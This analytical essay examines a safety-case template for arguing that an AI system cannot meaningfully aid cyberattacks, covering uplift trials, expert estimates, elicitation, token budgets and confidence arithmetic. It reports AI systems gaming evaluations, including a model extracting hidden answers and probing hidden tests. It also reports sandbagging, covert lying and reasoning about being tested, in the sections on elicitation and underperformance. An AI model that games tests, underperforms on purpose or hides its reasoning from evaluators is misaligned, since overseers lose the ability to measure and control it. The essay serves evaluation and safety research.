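A fully automated test cannot detect cooperation between a person and the system, and the intermediate set-up, in which a supervisor gives the system hints, detects it only partly. A supervisor who knows how to attack websites will give better hints than a data analyst would. But if the testers record how much help the system needed on each task, a reviewer can ask whether an analyst could have given that help.

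### What trials have found

The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial that the UK institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Half of the 157 participants had access to AI tools, with models including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had none. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three chains of tasks, each simulating an attack from start to finish.

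Access to AI mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a chain. Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. AI helped most on the first questions of a chain, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as help with basic skills and the motivation to continue. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not significant either.

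A developer could easily be too reassured by these results, because a trial with too few participants can miss a real effect. If 40 novices had AI, 40 did not, and 30% of those without it completed the easiest chain, a measured gain of 18 points would have a 95% interval from about −3 to +39 points. The trial would need about 110 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. A developer who counted "no significant uplift" as evidence of inability would benefit from running a smaller trial. The developer should instead have to show that the top of the interval is below a limit it set in advance.

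The trial also differs from what the template requires in two ways. C2.1, the claim that the system would not uplift anyone who uses conventional attacks, has to hold without safeguards, but half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times. The refusals probably reduced the measured effect. Aguirre and colleagues also define uplift as the difference AI makes to people of the same skill, whereas the template asks whether assisted non-experts reach an apprentice's level, which depends on their starting skill as well as the size of the gain.

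The results went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when processes stopped responding. Participants in the first study had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out such attacks. That seems plausible, but they tested the agent rather than novices using it, and a novice might not recognise a stalled process. Still, a developer of such a system could not defend C3.1 with these tasks, whatever a new trial found, because the agent did so well by itself.

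Observational data from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and training, point in a different direction from the trial. The company compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, in a three-day event with 36 challenges. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams gained a lot and less skilled teams had weaker outcomes. Hack The Box reports that the AI teams' advantage was greatest on medium-difficulty tasks and smaller among the top 5% of teams. The teams chose whether to use AI, so the difference may reflect which teams chose it, and the company has a commercial interest in how people see AI skills. But if the pattern is real, it undermines the template's premise that weaker attackers benefit first, which has limited support from the RAND trial.

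Of these studies, only RAND's first was a randomised trial of AI help with hacking, and it lacked the comparison with unaided apprentices that C3.1 needs. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) found that non-experts became significantly better at detecting intrusions when they worked with a language model, but detection is a defender's task. A developer filling in the template would have to run its own trial, and repeat it whenever the system or the tools around it improved substantially. The apprentices' unaided scores would stay valid for longer, because people's abilities change more slowly than AI systems do.

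### Asking experts instead of testing people

Goemans and colleagues also accept a cheaper form of support, expert estimates of how well a given type of attacker would do on the tasks. Two studies by the safety organisation SaferAI show how difficult such judgments are. Their experts had to answer the harder question of how a system's ability on test tasks would change the chances of a real attack. That is close to what C5.2 requires, since the pass mark has to correspond to real-world usefulness.

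In the first, a pilot called *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) told the experts that a criminal group trying to plant malware in a large company had a 25% chance of developing and deploying it without AI. The experts then read about five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated, for each one, the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest its AI system could solve. They had 15 minutes per task, including a discussion. The estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a system that could solve the hardest tasks.

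These figures suggest that usefulness rises gradually, with no sharp point at which a system becomes dangerous. The experts thought that even the systems of early 2025 added 5 to 10 percentage points to the chance of success. That doesn't contradict C3.1, because a criminal group can succeed somewhat more often without reaching a higher tier. But a system that scores below the apprentice mark may still give some help.

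The estimates are weak evidence. Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts to the pilot, but only seven answered every question, and they had to exclude the answers of two who had misunderstood the exercise. The experts also disagreed widely.

The second study, by Murray, Quarks and colleagues, was more careful. Nine of the 43 invited experts estimated the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized businesses. They worked separately, discussed their estimates in a workshop and then revised them. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence for every combination of risk factor and test task. This one scenario could require 50 sets of estimates per person in each round.

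If experts all have the same information, those whose estimates are far from the group's average should be less certain. Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between each expert's distance from the average and the width of the range they gave. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts held unusual views with little extra doubt. One expert gave the same estimate for every task linked to a factor, and another gave a value three times lower than the starting figure for attacks without AI. The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks got harder.

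Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at present. They published them so that experts could see where they disagree, which is also what Goemans and colleagues hoped to achieve with the template. A developer can use expert estimates to find disagreements, but putting the average of nine people's guesses into C5.2 as though it were a measured score would be much riskier. Even if the experts had agreed, they might all have been wrong, since nobody has observed the real success rates.

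### Where the whole argument relies on experts

Expert judgment supports every step from the list of attack scenarios down to the test result.

| Evidence | What the experts judge | What could show they were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| E3.1 | Whether the developer chose the right attack scenarios | Attacks outside the list |
| E5.1, E5.2 | Whether the tasks resemble a real attack | Results on realistic networks |
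| E5.1, E5.2 | Whether the pass mark matches an apprentice's ability | Scores of real apprentices |
| E6.1 | Whether to test the system alone, with hints or with people | Results from the set-ups the developer left out |
| E7.1 | Whether anyone made a mistake in running or interpreting the tests | A repeat by another team |

Judgment is most reliable at the last of these steps, because a reviewer can inspect the test records. For example, Sperisen and colleagues noticed that one AI model had used progress another model had already made against the same target. The score alone would have overstated the later model's ability, but someone who read the records could find the problem. An expert can also point out a missing scenario or a broken task, and such an objection is useful even if only one person raises it.

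Experts find it much harder to confirm that nothing is missing, or to state a score for people nobody has tested. The pass mark is the easiest of these judgments to check, because a developer can test apprentices. The developer should therefore use expert estimates of the mark only until it has real scores. Before running the baseline study, it could ask its experts to write down the scores they expect. The size of their errors would help a reviewer decide how far to trust the same experts on questions that no experiment can settle.

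The template allows the same experts to appear at every step. The UK institute is the clearest example. Its staff co-wrote the template and advised on the risk models, it commissioned the RAND trial, and it has its own task suites and human timings. If a developer cited the Institute in E3.1, E5.2, E6.1 and E7.1, the case would seem to have four supports, but a mistaken assumption shared by the Institute's staff could weaken all of them. Individual researchers also appear more than once. Jair Aguirre, who led the RAND trial, co-wrote the second SaferAI study with Steve Barrett and Alejandro Tlaie, who had both worked on Barrett and colleagues' earlier analysis of the template. This overlap is normal in a small field where few people have the necessary knowledge, and it doesn't suggest bad faith.

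The overlap matters most where one group is supposed to catch another's mistakes. If the experts who set the pass mark have a 20% chance of missing a serious problem, and independent reviewers also have a 20% chance, both will miss it 4% of the time. If the reviewers are the same people, or learned the same assumptions from the same colleagues, the chance of both missing it stays close to 20%. Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in people from outside the developer explicitly to find flaws in the argument. For the pass mark, at least one of them should have trained or managed apprentices and had no part in choosing the tasks.

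## From a test score to a claim of inability: evaluation set-ups and elicitation

After choosing tasks and a threshold score, the developer has to decide who or what will attempt the tasks. Goemans and colleagues describe three evaluation set-ups. In a fully automated evaluation, the system works alone inside agent software, which lets it run commands and read the results, and a program grades its answers. In an automated evaluation with human oversight, a person can add prompts, adjust the agent software or give other guidance. Testers can vary this help to find the least the system needs to succeed. In a human uplift experiment, people chat with the system while they attempt the tasks, and a comparison group works without it.

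A developer may need more than one set-up for the same risk model. Uplift experiments are expensive and hard to run well. They also miss the case where a skilled attacker builds an agent around the system, which automated tests cover. Side-claim C6.x is that the developer's choice of set-ups adequately addresses the risk model. The evidence, E6.1, is expert input. The experts might document existing practice, analyse what each set-up can show, or ask outsiders to check the choice.

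None of the set-ups quite matches how an amateur would probably use a strong system now. In the template's uplift experiment, people have only a chat window, and in its automated tests, a professional evaluator runs the agent. Neither covers a data analyst who installs a ready-made coding agent, gives it a goal and occasionally tells it to continue. Sperisen and colleagues' agent needed almost no help to finish RAND's attack challenges, which suggests that this is the case to worry about. A developer could cover it by giving the people in an uplift experiment an agent instead of a chatbot.

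Goemans and colleagues develop the rest of the argument only for automated evaluation with human oversight. They note that an uplift experiment would also need participants with the skill and determination of real attackers, but the diagram has no claims or evidence about this requirement. A developer who relied on such an experiment would have to write that part of the safety case without a template.

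### From "cannot" to "did not"

For each set-up, the developer wants to claim that the system cannot exceed the threshold, but the test shows only that it did not (C7.1). Step A6 substitutes the claim about the result for the claim about ability, which is justified only if no under-elicitation occurred (side-claim C7.x).

Let S be the system's measured score, θ the threshold, and g the elicitation gap, meaning the extra score that a real attacker could have got out of the system. C7.1 is S ≤ θ. The claim about ability is S + g ≤ θ, which gives

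g ≤ θ − S

In the earlier example, the threshold is 12 tasks out of 40 and the system solves 9. The claim about ability is true only if the gap is at most 3 tasks. If better prompts would have won the system four more, C7.1 would still be true and the developer's conclusion would be false. (This leaves out luck, which needs its own margin.)

C7.x sets the gap g to zero, which is a stronger claim than the argument needs. A developer could defend the weaker claim that the gap is smaller than the margin. The developer would then have to estimate the gap, which the template never requires.

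A reviewer has to know that S is right before considering the gap. The evidence for C7.1 is the test result plus E7.1, which consists of independent reviews or further analyses that rule out serious errors in running or interpreting the test. Interpretation can matter a great deal, as METR (2026) found in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in another it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

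| How METR counted the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It relied instead on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

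The standard method counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives the lowest score and may understate the model's ability. An attempt that involves cheating doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task properly. The problem would be worse in a hacking suite, because breaking into the test environment is itself hacking. A developer should report the score both ways and rely on the higher one, since overestimating the model's ability is the safer error in an inability argument.

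Independent review has limits too. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR did not change its conclusions or tone in response, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### How hard the testers have to try

Step A7 splits C7.x into two claims. C8.1 is that there was no *prosaic* under-elicitation, where the testers put less effort into elicitation than the attacker in the risk model could foreseeably manage. (The paper's text once labels this claim C7.1, which is also its label for the test result.) C8.2 is that the system did not sandbag, or deliberately underperform.

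The standard for C8.1 therefore depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues think limited effort may be enough when the attacker is unsophisticated, while sophisticated attackers call for more thorough work. At the most demanding level, state-of-the-art elicitation, testers write and refine prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, build agent software around it, and fine-tune it on examples of successful work. They try these changes on a development set of practice tasks separate from the final test. They repeat this until they see no more spurious failures, which have incidental causes such as a broken tool, and further effort brings diminishing returns. Ideally they stop only when they know of no method that would predictably bring a large improvement.

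The lower standard for unsophisticated attackers made more sense in 2024 than it does now. A data analyst with the template's $1,000 can use good agent software that other people have published, and running it is cheap. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular, gives an average cost of about $10 for an attempt at a task with a limit of 50 million tokens, and a maximum below $60. AISI's earlier tests had stopped at 2.5 million tokens.

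With $1,000, the analyst can buy roughly a hundred such attempts. If the system succeeds at a task once in a hundred tries on average, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Testers who try the same task ten times will see no success about 90% of the time and will record that the system can't do it. An attacker on a live network may set off an alarm before making a hundred attempts, but someone looking for a flaw in a downloaded copy of a program can try as often as the money allows.

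### What better elicitation has gained

Palisade Research, which organised the competition described in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, cites several cases where a later team got far higher scores than the original testers. Google's Project Zero greatly improved on Meta's published results for its CyberSecEval 2 benchmark by making simple changes to an agent. A Palisade team spent five weeks improving an agent for InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking exercises. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports gains from fine-tuning a small open model on synthetic records of hacking sessions, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) covers the effect of larger token limits.

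| Change | What the testers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agent software | Buffer overflow tasks, CyberSecEval 2 | 5% | 100% |
| New agent software | Advanced memory corruption tasks, CyberSecEval 2 | 24% | 76% |
| Five weeks' work on the agent | InterCode-CTF, using GPT-4o | Up to 40% | 92% |
| Fine-tuning | NYU CTF Bench, using the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 | 2.0% | 7.7% |
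| Limit raised from 2.5 to 50 million tokens | Task length that frontier models complete 80% of the time | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |
| The same | The same, for one recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |

A system that solves 9 of 40 tasks when the threshold is 12 has a margin of 7.5 percentage points. Each of the three gains from agent software is more than 50 points. Fine-tuning almost quadrupled the small model's score, but the gain would fit within the margin only because the model started near zero.

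These gains are probably not typical. Palisade chose its examples to show that testers had underestimated AI systems, and a company that elicits well from the start leaves less for others to find. Palisade's March 2025 competition is a better guide to how much can still be gained after a serious effort. The organisers set the difficulty so that their existing agent would solve about half of the 20 challenges. It solved 14, but four of the seven agents competing for the $7,500 prize pool solved 19. One of those four was Anthropic's off-the-shelf Claude Code with a prompt for hacking challenges, another took an individual contestant 17 hours to design, and a third had taken its developers about 500 hours. The teams may have used different models as well as different software, so the five extra challenges are only a rough measure of the gap.

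A week later Palisade entered its Claude Code agent in a larger competition, and it solved 5 of 62 challenges. The best AI agent solved 20. About two thirds of the challenges required interacting with outside machines, which Palisade's software was not designed to do. A developer who took the score of 5 at face value would have mistaken a fault in the software for a limit of the model. Elicitation should remove this kind of spurious failure.

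### Token budgets

A token limit set to control costs can make a model look less capable than it is, and this effect is easy to overlook. AISI and Irregular found that models released from November 2025 onwards could benefit from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. No model had finished "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, with a limit below 30 million.

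A low token limit affects long tasks most because agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. AISI warns that a failure under such a limit may mean that the agent ran out of tokens, not that it lacked the ability. The limit can also change how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in task length is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

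Getting a model to use so many tokens takes a little engineering. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used three deliberately simple techniques with every model. It allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the model replaced the older parts with its own summary. The model could also submit up to 999 answers, so a wrong answer did not end the attempt.

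Other results are less dramatic. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit a limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, but doubling the limit barely raised its score. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rises with budget, but far from uniformly.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or 5 to 6 points per doubling. In a suite of 40 tasks, such as Cybench, one doubling would add about two solved tasks, a gain testers could easily miss. The model in the January study may also have reached its limit. AISI says that until recently,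 many models levelled off quickly.

AISI's finding makes "diminishing returns" a bad stopping rule. If each doubling of the budget adds the same amount to the score, every extra point takes a bigger increase in budget than the one before it, so returns diminish from the beginning while the score keeps climbing. Testers could stop almost anywhere and claim to have followed the rule. AISI proposes checking whether the hardest task a model can solve has stopped getting harder as the budget grows. *Beyond Success Rate* suggests working out from a finished run what the score would have been with a lower limit, which lets testers plot score against budget without a separate run for every budget.

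The same finding weakens E6.1, the expert support for the choice of set-ups, because experts who documented existing practice in early 2025 would have recorded token limits that now look far too low.

### The evidence that testers tried hard enough

Three kinds of evidence support C8.1. E8.1 covers the elicitation process. It includes a report on what the testers tried, the transcripts of individual runs, an independent review of both, adherence to outside guidelines such as METR's, and governance audits, for example against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The transcripts are the most useful of these because a reviewer can see in them whether an agent crashed, ran out of tokens or gave up for a trivial reason. A governance audit can show that a company has sensible procedures, but such a company can still build a bad agent.

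E8.2 is evidence that the testers keep up with the best techniques. They might follow public leaderboards such as Cybench's and watch GitHub and new research for improvements to similar models. Defeater D8.1 is that some people have reasons to keep their improvements secret. Palisade, for example, invited nine start-ups that specialise in AI hacking to its competition, and none accepted, though another joined on its own initiative. Palisade guessed that these companies either serve particular customers and don't need to prove themselves in public, or rely on other forms of credibility. Criminals and intelligence agencies have much stronger reasons for secrecy.

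E8.3 is evidence from supervised fine-tuning, in which the testers train the system on demonstrations of the task done well. If the system's score hardly rises after this training, its first score was probably close to its full ability. The defeater here is D8.2, but Goemans and colleagues use that label for two different doubts. In their discussion of prosaic under-elicitation, it is the possibility that a state has better training data than the testers, such as a private collection of vulnerabilities. In their discussion of sandbagging, it is the possibility that fine-tuning fails to bring out an ability the system already has, even if nobody has better data.

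The confusion matters because one doubt applies more widely than the other. A state's private data hardly matters for a risk model about a data analyst, who has no such data, but failed fine-tuning matters for every attacker. Goemans and colleagues offer a remedy only for the doubt about private data, so a reviewer who marked D8.2 as answered could overlook the doubt about fine-tuning.

The template's remedy, as for D8.1, is "sufficiently conservative capability thresholds". The threshold should be low enough that a system could improve somewhat in an attacker's hands without becoming dangerous. In terms of the inequality above, the developer makes θ − S large so that it can tolerate a large g. This is sensible, but the template never specifies how large θ − S should be.

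The limit on a system's score depends heavily on how much the developer thinks its test underestimates the system. If an apprentice solves 12 of 40 tasks and better agent software could multiply the system's score by 2.3, as it did for GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF, the system may solve at most 5 tasks in the developer's test. If fine-tuning could multiply the score by 3.85, as in *Cyber-Zero*, the limit is 3. If both gains were possible and multiplied each other, the limit would be 1, and nearly every system that knows anything about hacking would exceed it.

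The remedy also relies on C5.2, the claim that the threshold is in the right place, to account for any ability the testers failed to bring out. The evidence for C5.2, human scores and expert estimates, can show how many tasks an apprentice solves, but not how much ability the testers missed. The diagram doesn't show that the threshold has this second purpose, because nothing connects D8.1 or D8.2 to C5.2.

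A developer could add a claim that states the margin and support it with evidence about elicitation. One way to get such evidence is to pay outside teams to beat the developer's score on the development tasks. If the best team solved 2 more of the 40 tasks than the developer had, a margin of 3 tasks would be small but defensible. If it solved 10 more, the developer would know its own elicitation was poor. The teams would need a version of the model without safeguards, so the developer would have to vet them. Even the best team might do worse than a well-funded attacker.

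### Systems that underperform on purpose

Goemans and colleagues called sandbagging a hypothetical failure in 2024 and thought the frontier models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, was less confident. Its paper *Toward Safety Cases For AI Scheming*, published at about the same time, reported that some public systems were capable of basic scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with their developers' intentions. The paper also listed assumptions a safety case might need, including that a system can be shown not to sandbag, and described many of them as open problems.

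Goemans and colleagues also considered sandbagging less relevant to a safety case about misuse. This is doubtful, because a system that holds back in a test may not hold back for a user. If it underperforms in the test to avoid restrictions, it has no such reason to hold back when a criminal asks for help, and the developer would have a low score for a dangerous product.

Since 2024 researchers have observed sandbagging in controlled tests. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study with OpenAI, found covert behaviour, including lying and sandbagging, in frontier models from several companies. The researchers never told the models to behave covertly, but designed situations where doing so would be useful. In one test, a model answers questions after learning that a high score will have an unwelcome consequence, such as not being deployed.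 According to OpenAI, the rate of misbehaviour in this test rose from 1.7% late in the capabilities training of its o3 model to 10.8% in the version it released.

Such a test makes the consequence obvious, unlike an ordinary hacking evaluation. Apollo Research does not think that the models it tested were capable of the most worrying forms of scheming. It found no evidence that they pursued harmful long-term goals on their own initiative, and their covert actions were mostly reactions to the situation. So these results do not show that sandbagging has lowered any developer's cyber scores, but a developer can no longer support C8.2 by saying that models are incapable of sandbagging.

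Whether a system sandbags depends partly on whether it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo and OpenAI compared early and late versions of a model from the same OpenAI training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The early version explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 2.0% of responses, and the late version did so in 20.6%.

That figure is easy to overinterpret. OpenAI later explained that the increase occurred on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves well. On capability evaluations, which are closer to the template's tests, the same measure stayed at zero throughout, though reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored increased on both. Those capability evaluations were hard engineering tasks, and a model may react differently to a hacking test. A model that recognises a test also does not necessarily underperform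 on it. Apollo found that o3 took fewer covert actions when it reasoned that it was being evaluated.

The incentive seems to affect how much o3 reasons about being evaluated. This reasoning did not show the same increase during training when OpenAI reversed the sandbagging test so that a *low* score would block deployment. Dangerous-capability evaluations have an incentive like the original test's, because a high score can lead to restrictions, and a model could learn this from published safety policies.

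Developers now routinely look for sandbagging, a clear change from 2024. OpenAI added it as a research category to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on possible sandbagging in dangerous-capability evaluations. According to *Sandbagging*, a third-party summary, Anthropic had another of its models grade 1,000 evaluation transcripts for signs such as refusal and deliberate inaccuracy.

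Reviewers reading transcripts can miss a model's reasons if the model doesn't write them down. In one of OpenAI's alignment tests, the share of responses containing reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% at the end of capabilities training to 2.7% at release. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or only stopped writing down the wrong ones.

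In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi argues that large-scale sandbagging would be hard to hide, because a model would have to be a good deal smarter to disguise it across so many different tests and baselines with so many people watching. This argument is reasonable for a company that tests as widely as Anthropic. It is weaker for a developer who follows the template's example and uses two task suites, especially as the template's margin may be only a few tasks wide. The blogger also thinks a misaligned model could pass all the evaluations with relatively simple strategies if it settled on them during training without anyone noticing.

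### Fine-tuning as a check on sandbagging

The template's main defence against sandbagging is again E8.3, on the grounds that a system trained on correct solutions would find it hard to keep failing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* found that fine-tuning on the test tasks generally recovers deliberately withheld ability but sometimes also raises the scores of honest models, so a rise does not prove that a model was sandbagging.

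That ambiguity matters little for an inability argument, because the developer should use the higher score whatever the reason for the rise. A score that stays low is a more serious problem, because failed fine-tuning, one sense of D8.2, can seem an innocent explanation for it. The demonstrations may suit the testers' way of solving a task but not the system's. Goemans and colleagues describe a system that cannot learn from the demonstrations but could succeed by a strategy the testers never thought of. Fine-tuning may also fail to work, or teach the system to solve only the examples it has seen. Testers could check for this by trying demonstrations in several styles and including some of the system's own successful runs, but the template doesn't require them to do either.

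E8.3 thus supports both C8.1 and C8.2, so a fine-tuning run that fails for technical reasons weakens both. The developer would see no improvement in the score and might conclude that the model had no further capability to find, hidden or otherwise.

D8.3 is the possibility of a sudden, large jump in capability, which might let a scheming system resist fine-tuning. Goemans and colleagues suggest tracking how a model family's results change as the models grow. If the trend is smooth, a sudden jump is less likely. But Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored above the trend on cyber tasks, and in May 2026 AISI could not say whether their results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

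Using test scores for this purpose is also circular, because a system that jumped ahead and then sandbagged could score exactly where the trend predicted, leaving the curve smooth. Goemans and colleagues also mention pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text during its initial training. This is a better choice because the developer measures it before most of the training that might give a model reasons to hide its abilities. However, it is only loosely related to hacking, so a smooth loss curve would not rule out a jump in hacking ability.

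### Sources of under-elicitation that the template leaves out

The last side-claim, C8.x, is that prosaic under-elicitation and sandbagging are the only important sources of under-elicitation. Goemans and colleagues assume this without giving evidence. Whether it is true depends on how broadly a reader interprets "prosaic".

Refusals are an example. A model that declines to attack a server because of its safety training scores zero on the task, though the testers may have been careful and the model is not underperforming for strategic reasons. Developers can handle this by testing a version without the safety training, as OpenAI did when it gave METR a "railfree" GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals then count as prosaic, since a tester who ignored them would be doing less than a determined attacker could.

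Later improvements are harder to fit in. Prosaic under-elicitation covers only what an attacker could *reasonably foreseeably* do. Suppose that, six months after release, somebody publishes agent software that doubles the system's score, which no expert could have predicted. C8.1 is true because the testers met their standard, and C8.2 is true because the system never sandbagged. Yet the data analyst can download the software and do what the developer claimed was impossible. A fall in token prices would have a similar effect, because the analyst's $1,000 would buy more attempts.

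C8.x would be true by definition if "prosaic" covered every shortfall that the system does not cause deliberately, but C8.1 would then be a claim about all future techniques, which testing could not support. It seems more honest to keep the narrower definition and claim only that nobody could get the system over the threshold with the methods and prices of, say, the next three months. The developer would repeat the elicitation when that period ended or when a much better agent appeared. This would work only if the developer can withdraw the model.

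## Which steps carry the most weight

Goemans and colleagues treat every claim in the template as either true or false. They concede that a real developer would believe some claims more firmly than others, and suggest that future work could attach a probability to each claim and establish which defeaters matter most. A reader can compare the steps by asking whether the argument for C1.1 (the claim that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk) would fail without each step, how doubtful the step is, and whether anything else supports it.

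The first question doesn't separate the steps much, because the developer needs every claim in the chain and the failure of any one breaks the argument for C1.1. C1.1 may still be true, since a harmless system stays harmless even if the developer tested it badly. Some mistakes, such as leaked answers, don't weaken the argument because they only raise the system's score.

The table covers the eleven claims that a developer must support directly or assume. The other claims, such as C2.1 (no uplift through conventional attacks), follow from these.

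| Step | Support in the template | What happens if it fails | Doubt | Possible back-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2.x: conventional and novel attacks cover every attack | None (bare assumption) | Nobody examines attacks that fit neither category | Some as worded, little with better definitions | Better definitions |
| C2.2: the system poses no risk of novel attacks | Monitoring plan, two protocols | C1.1 loses one of its two main supports | High | Low scores on conventional attacks |
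| C3.x: the choice of attack scenarios is adequate | Outside risk modelling or review | The system may help attackers nobody tested | Low for a very weak system, high near the threshold | Tests with a more skilled attacker |
| C5.1: the tasks are good stand-ins | Expert input, experiments, forecasts | A dangerous system may fail the tasks | Moderate, since most known errors are false alarms | Simulated networks |
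| C5.2: the score threshold is right | Scores of real people or expert estimates | A dangerous system may stay below the threshold | High until someone tests apprentices | A lower threshold |
| C5.x: nothing else about the tasks matters | None (bare assumption) | Broken tasks may lower the score | Moderate | Solution scripts, transcripts |
| C6.x: the evaluation set-ups are adequate | Expert input | Nobody tests the most dangerous way to use the system | Moderate to high | A further set-up |
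| C7.1: the system did not exceed the threshold | Test result, second review | The inability argument ends | Low, apart from chance in a small suite | A repeat by another team |
| C8.1: the testers tried hard enough | Records, reviews, fine-tuning | Every score may be too low | High | A margin below the threshold |
| C8.2: the system did not underperform on purpose | Fine-tuning | Every score may be too low | Low for weak systems, higher for strong ones | Transcripts, many different tests |
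| C8.x: under-elicitation has no other important source | None (bare assumption) | A later improvement may lift the system over the threshold | High after a few months | Repeated elicitation |

### Three assumptions without evidence

The three unsupported assumptions are all claims that a list is complete, but they are not equally risky. A developer can fix C2.x by rewriting two definitions. C5.x is harder to defend, but most omissions from its list produce false alarms. The main exception is a broken task, which the developer can find by running a solution script.

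C8.x is the most dangerous step because better agent software or lower prices can make it fail after release, even if the developer has done everything right. Barrett and colleagues propose the term "contextual doubt" for doubts about outside circumstances that a developer can't control, and these examples fit it well. Testing before release can't remove such doubts.

Missing evidence is therefore a poor guide to where the argument is weakest. C2.x has no evidence, but that does little to weaken the argument, while C8.1 is one of the least secure claims in the template despite having three kinds of evidence.

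### How Assurance 2.0 passes confidence upwards

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets out the principles of their method for judging safety cases. The developer first builds a positive case, in which each step is logically valid and the evidence at the bottom is strong enough to treat the lowest claims as true. Critics then search for defeaters, and the developer must answer each one or change the system or the argument. Finally, someone assesses the small doubts that remain and decides whether to accept them. Until a defeater is resolved, the claim it attacks and every claim above it count as unsupported.

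Numbers come in only after the argument has passed these checks. A confidence of 0.9 in a claim means that the assessor believes there is a 90% chance it is true. The assessor gives a number to each claim that rests directly on evidence and to each side-claim, and then calculates upwards. Let C be a claim that the developer has split into parts S₁ to Sₙ, and let W be the side-claim that makes the split valid. The product method is

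conf(C) = conf(W) × conf(S₁) × … × conf(Sₙ)

The other method, the sum of doubts, adds up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence:

conf(C) ≥ 1 − [doubt(W) + doubt(S₁) + … + doubt(Sₙ)]

If subtracting the doubts from 1 gives a negative number, the assessor records zero. For a claim with two parts and a side-claim, each held with 0.9 confidence, multiplying the confidences gives 0.73, and subtracting the doubts from 1 gives at least 0.70.

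The product is exact only if the claims are independent, meaning that learning one is true would not change your confidence in the others. The sum of doubts gives a lower limit on overall confidence however the claims are related, so Barrett and colleagues are mistaken when they write that it needs the same assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, describe the sum as the more conservative calculation for correlated claims.

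### Seven components of the novel-attack argument

Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on part of their expanded argument for C2.2, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks. That part covers the seven-day rule for detecting a new kind of attack and taking the system offline. They invented the confidence values for illustration.

| Component | Confidence in the claim, given its evidence | Confidence in its side-claim | Product |
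|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The developer updates the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| The three activities follow one another without delay | – | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Multiplying the last column gives 0.17, which Barrett and colleagues round to 0.2. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts method gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which they record as 0. Both methods leave little confidence in the conclusion, even though every input is at least 0.6.

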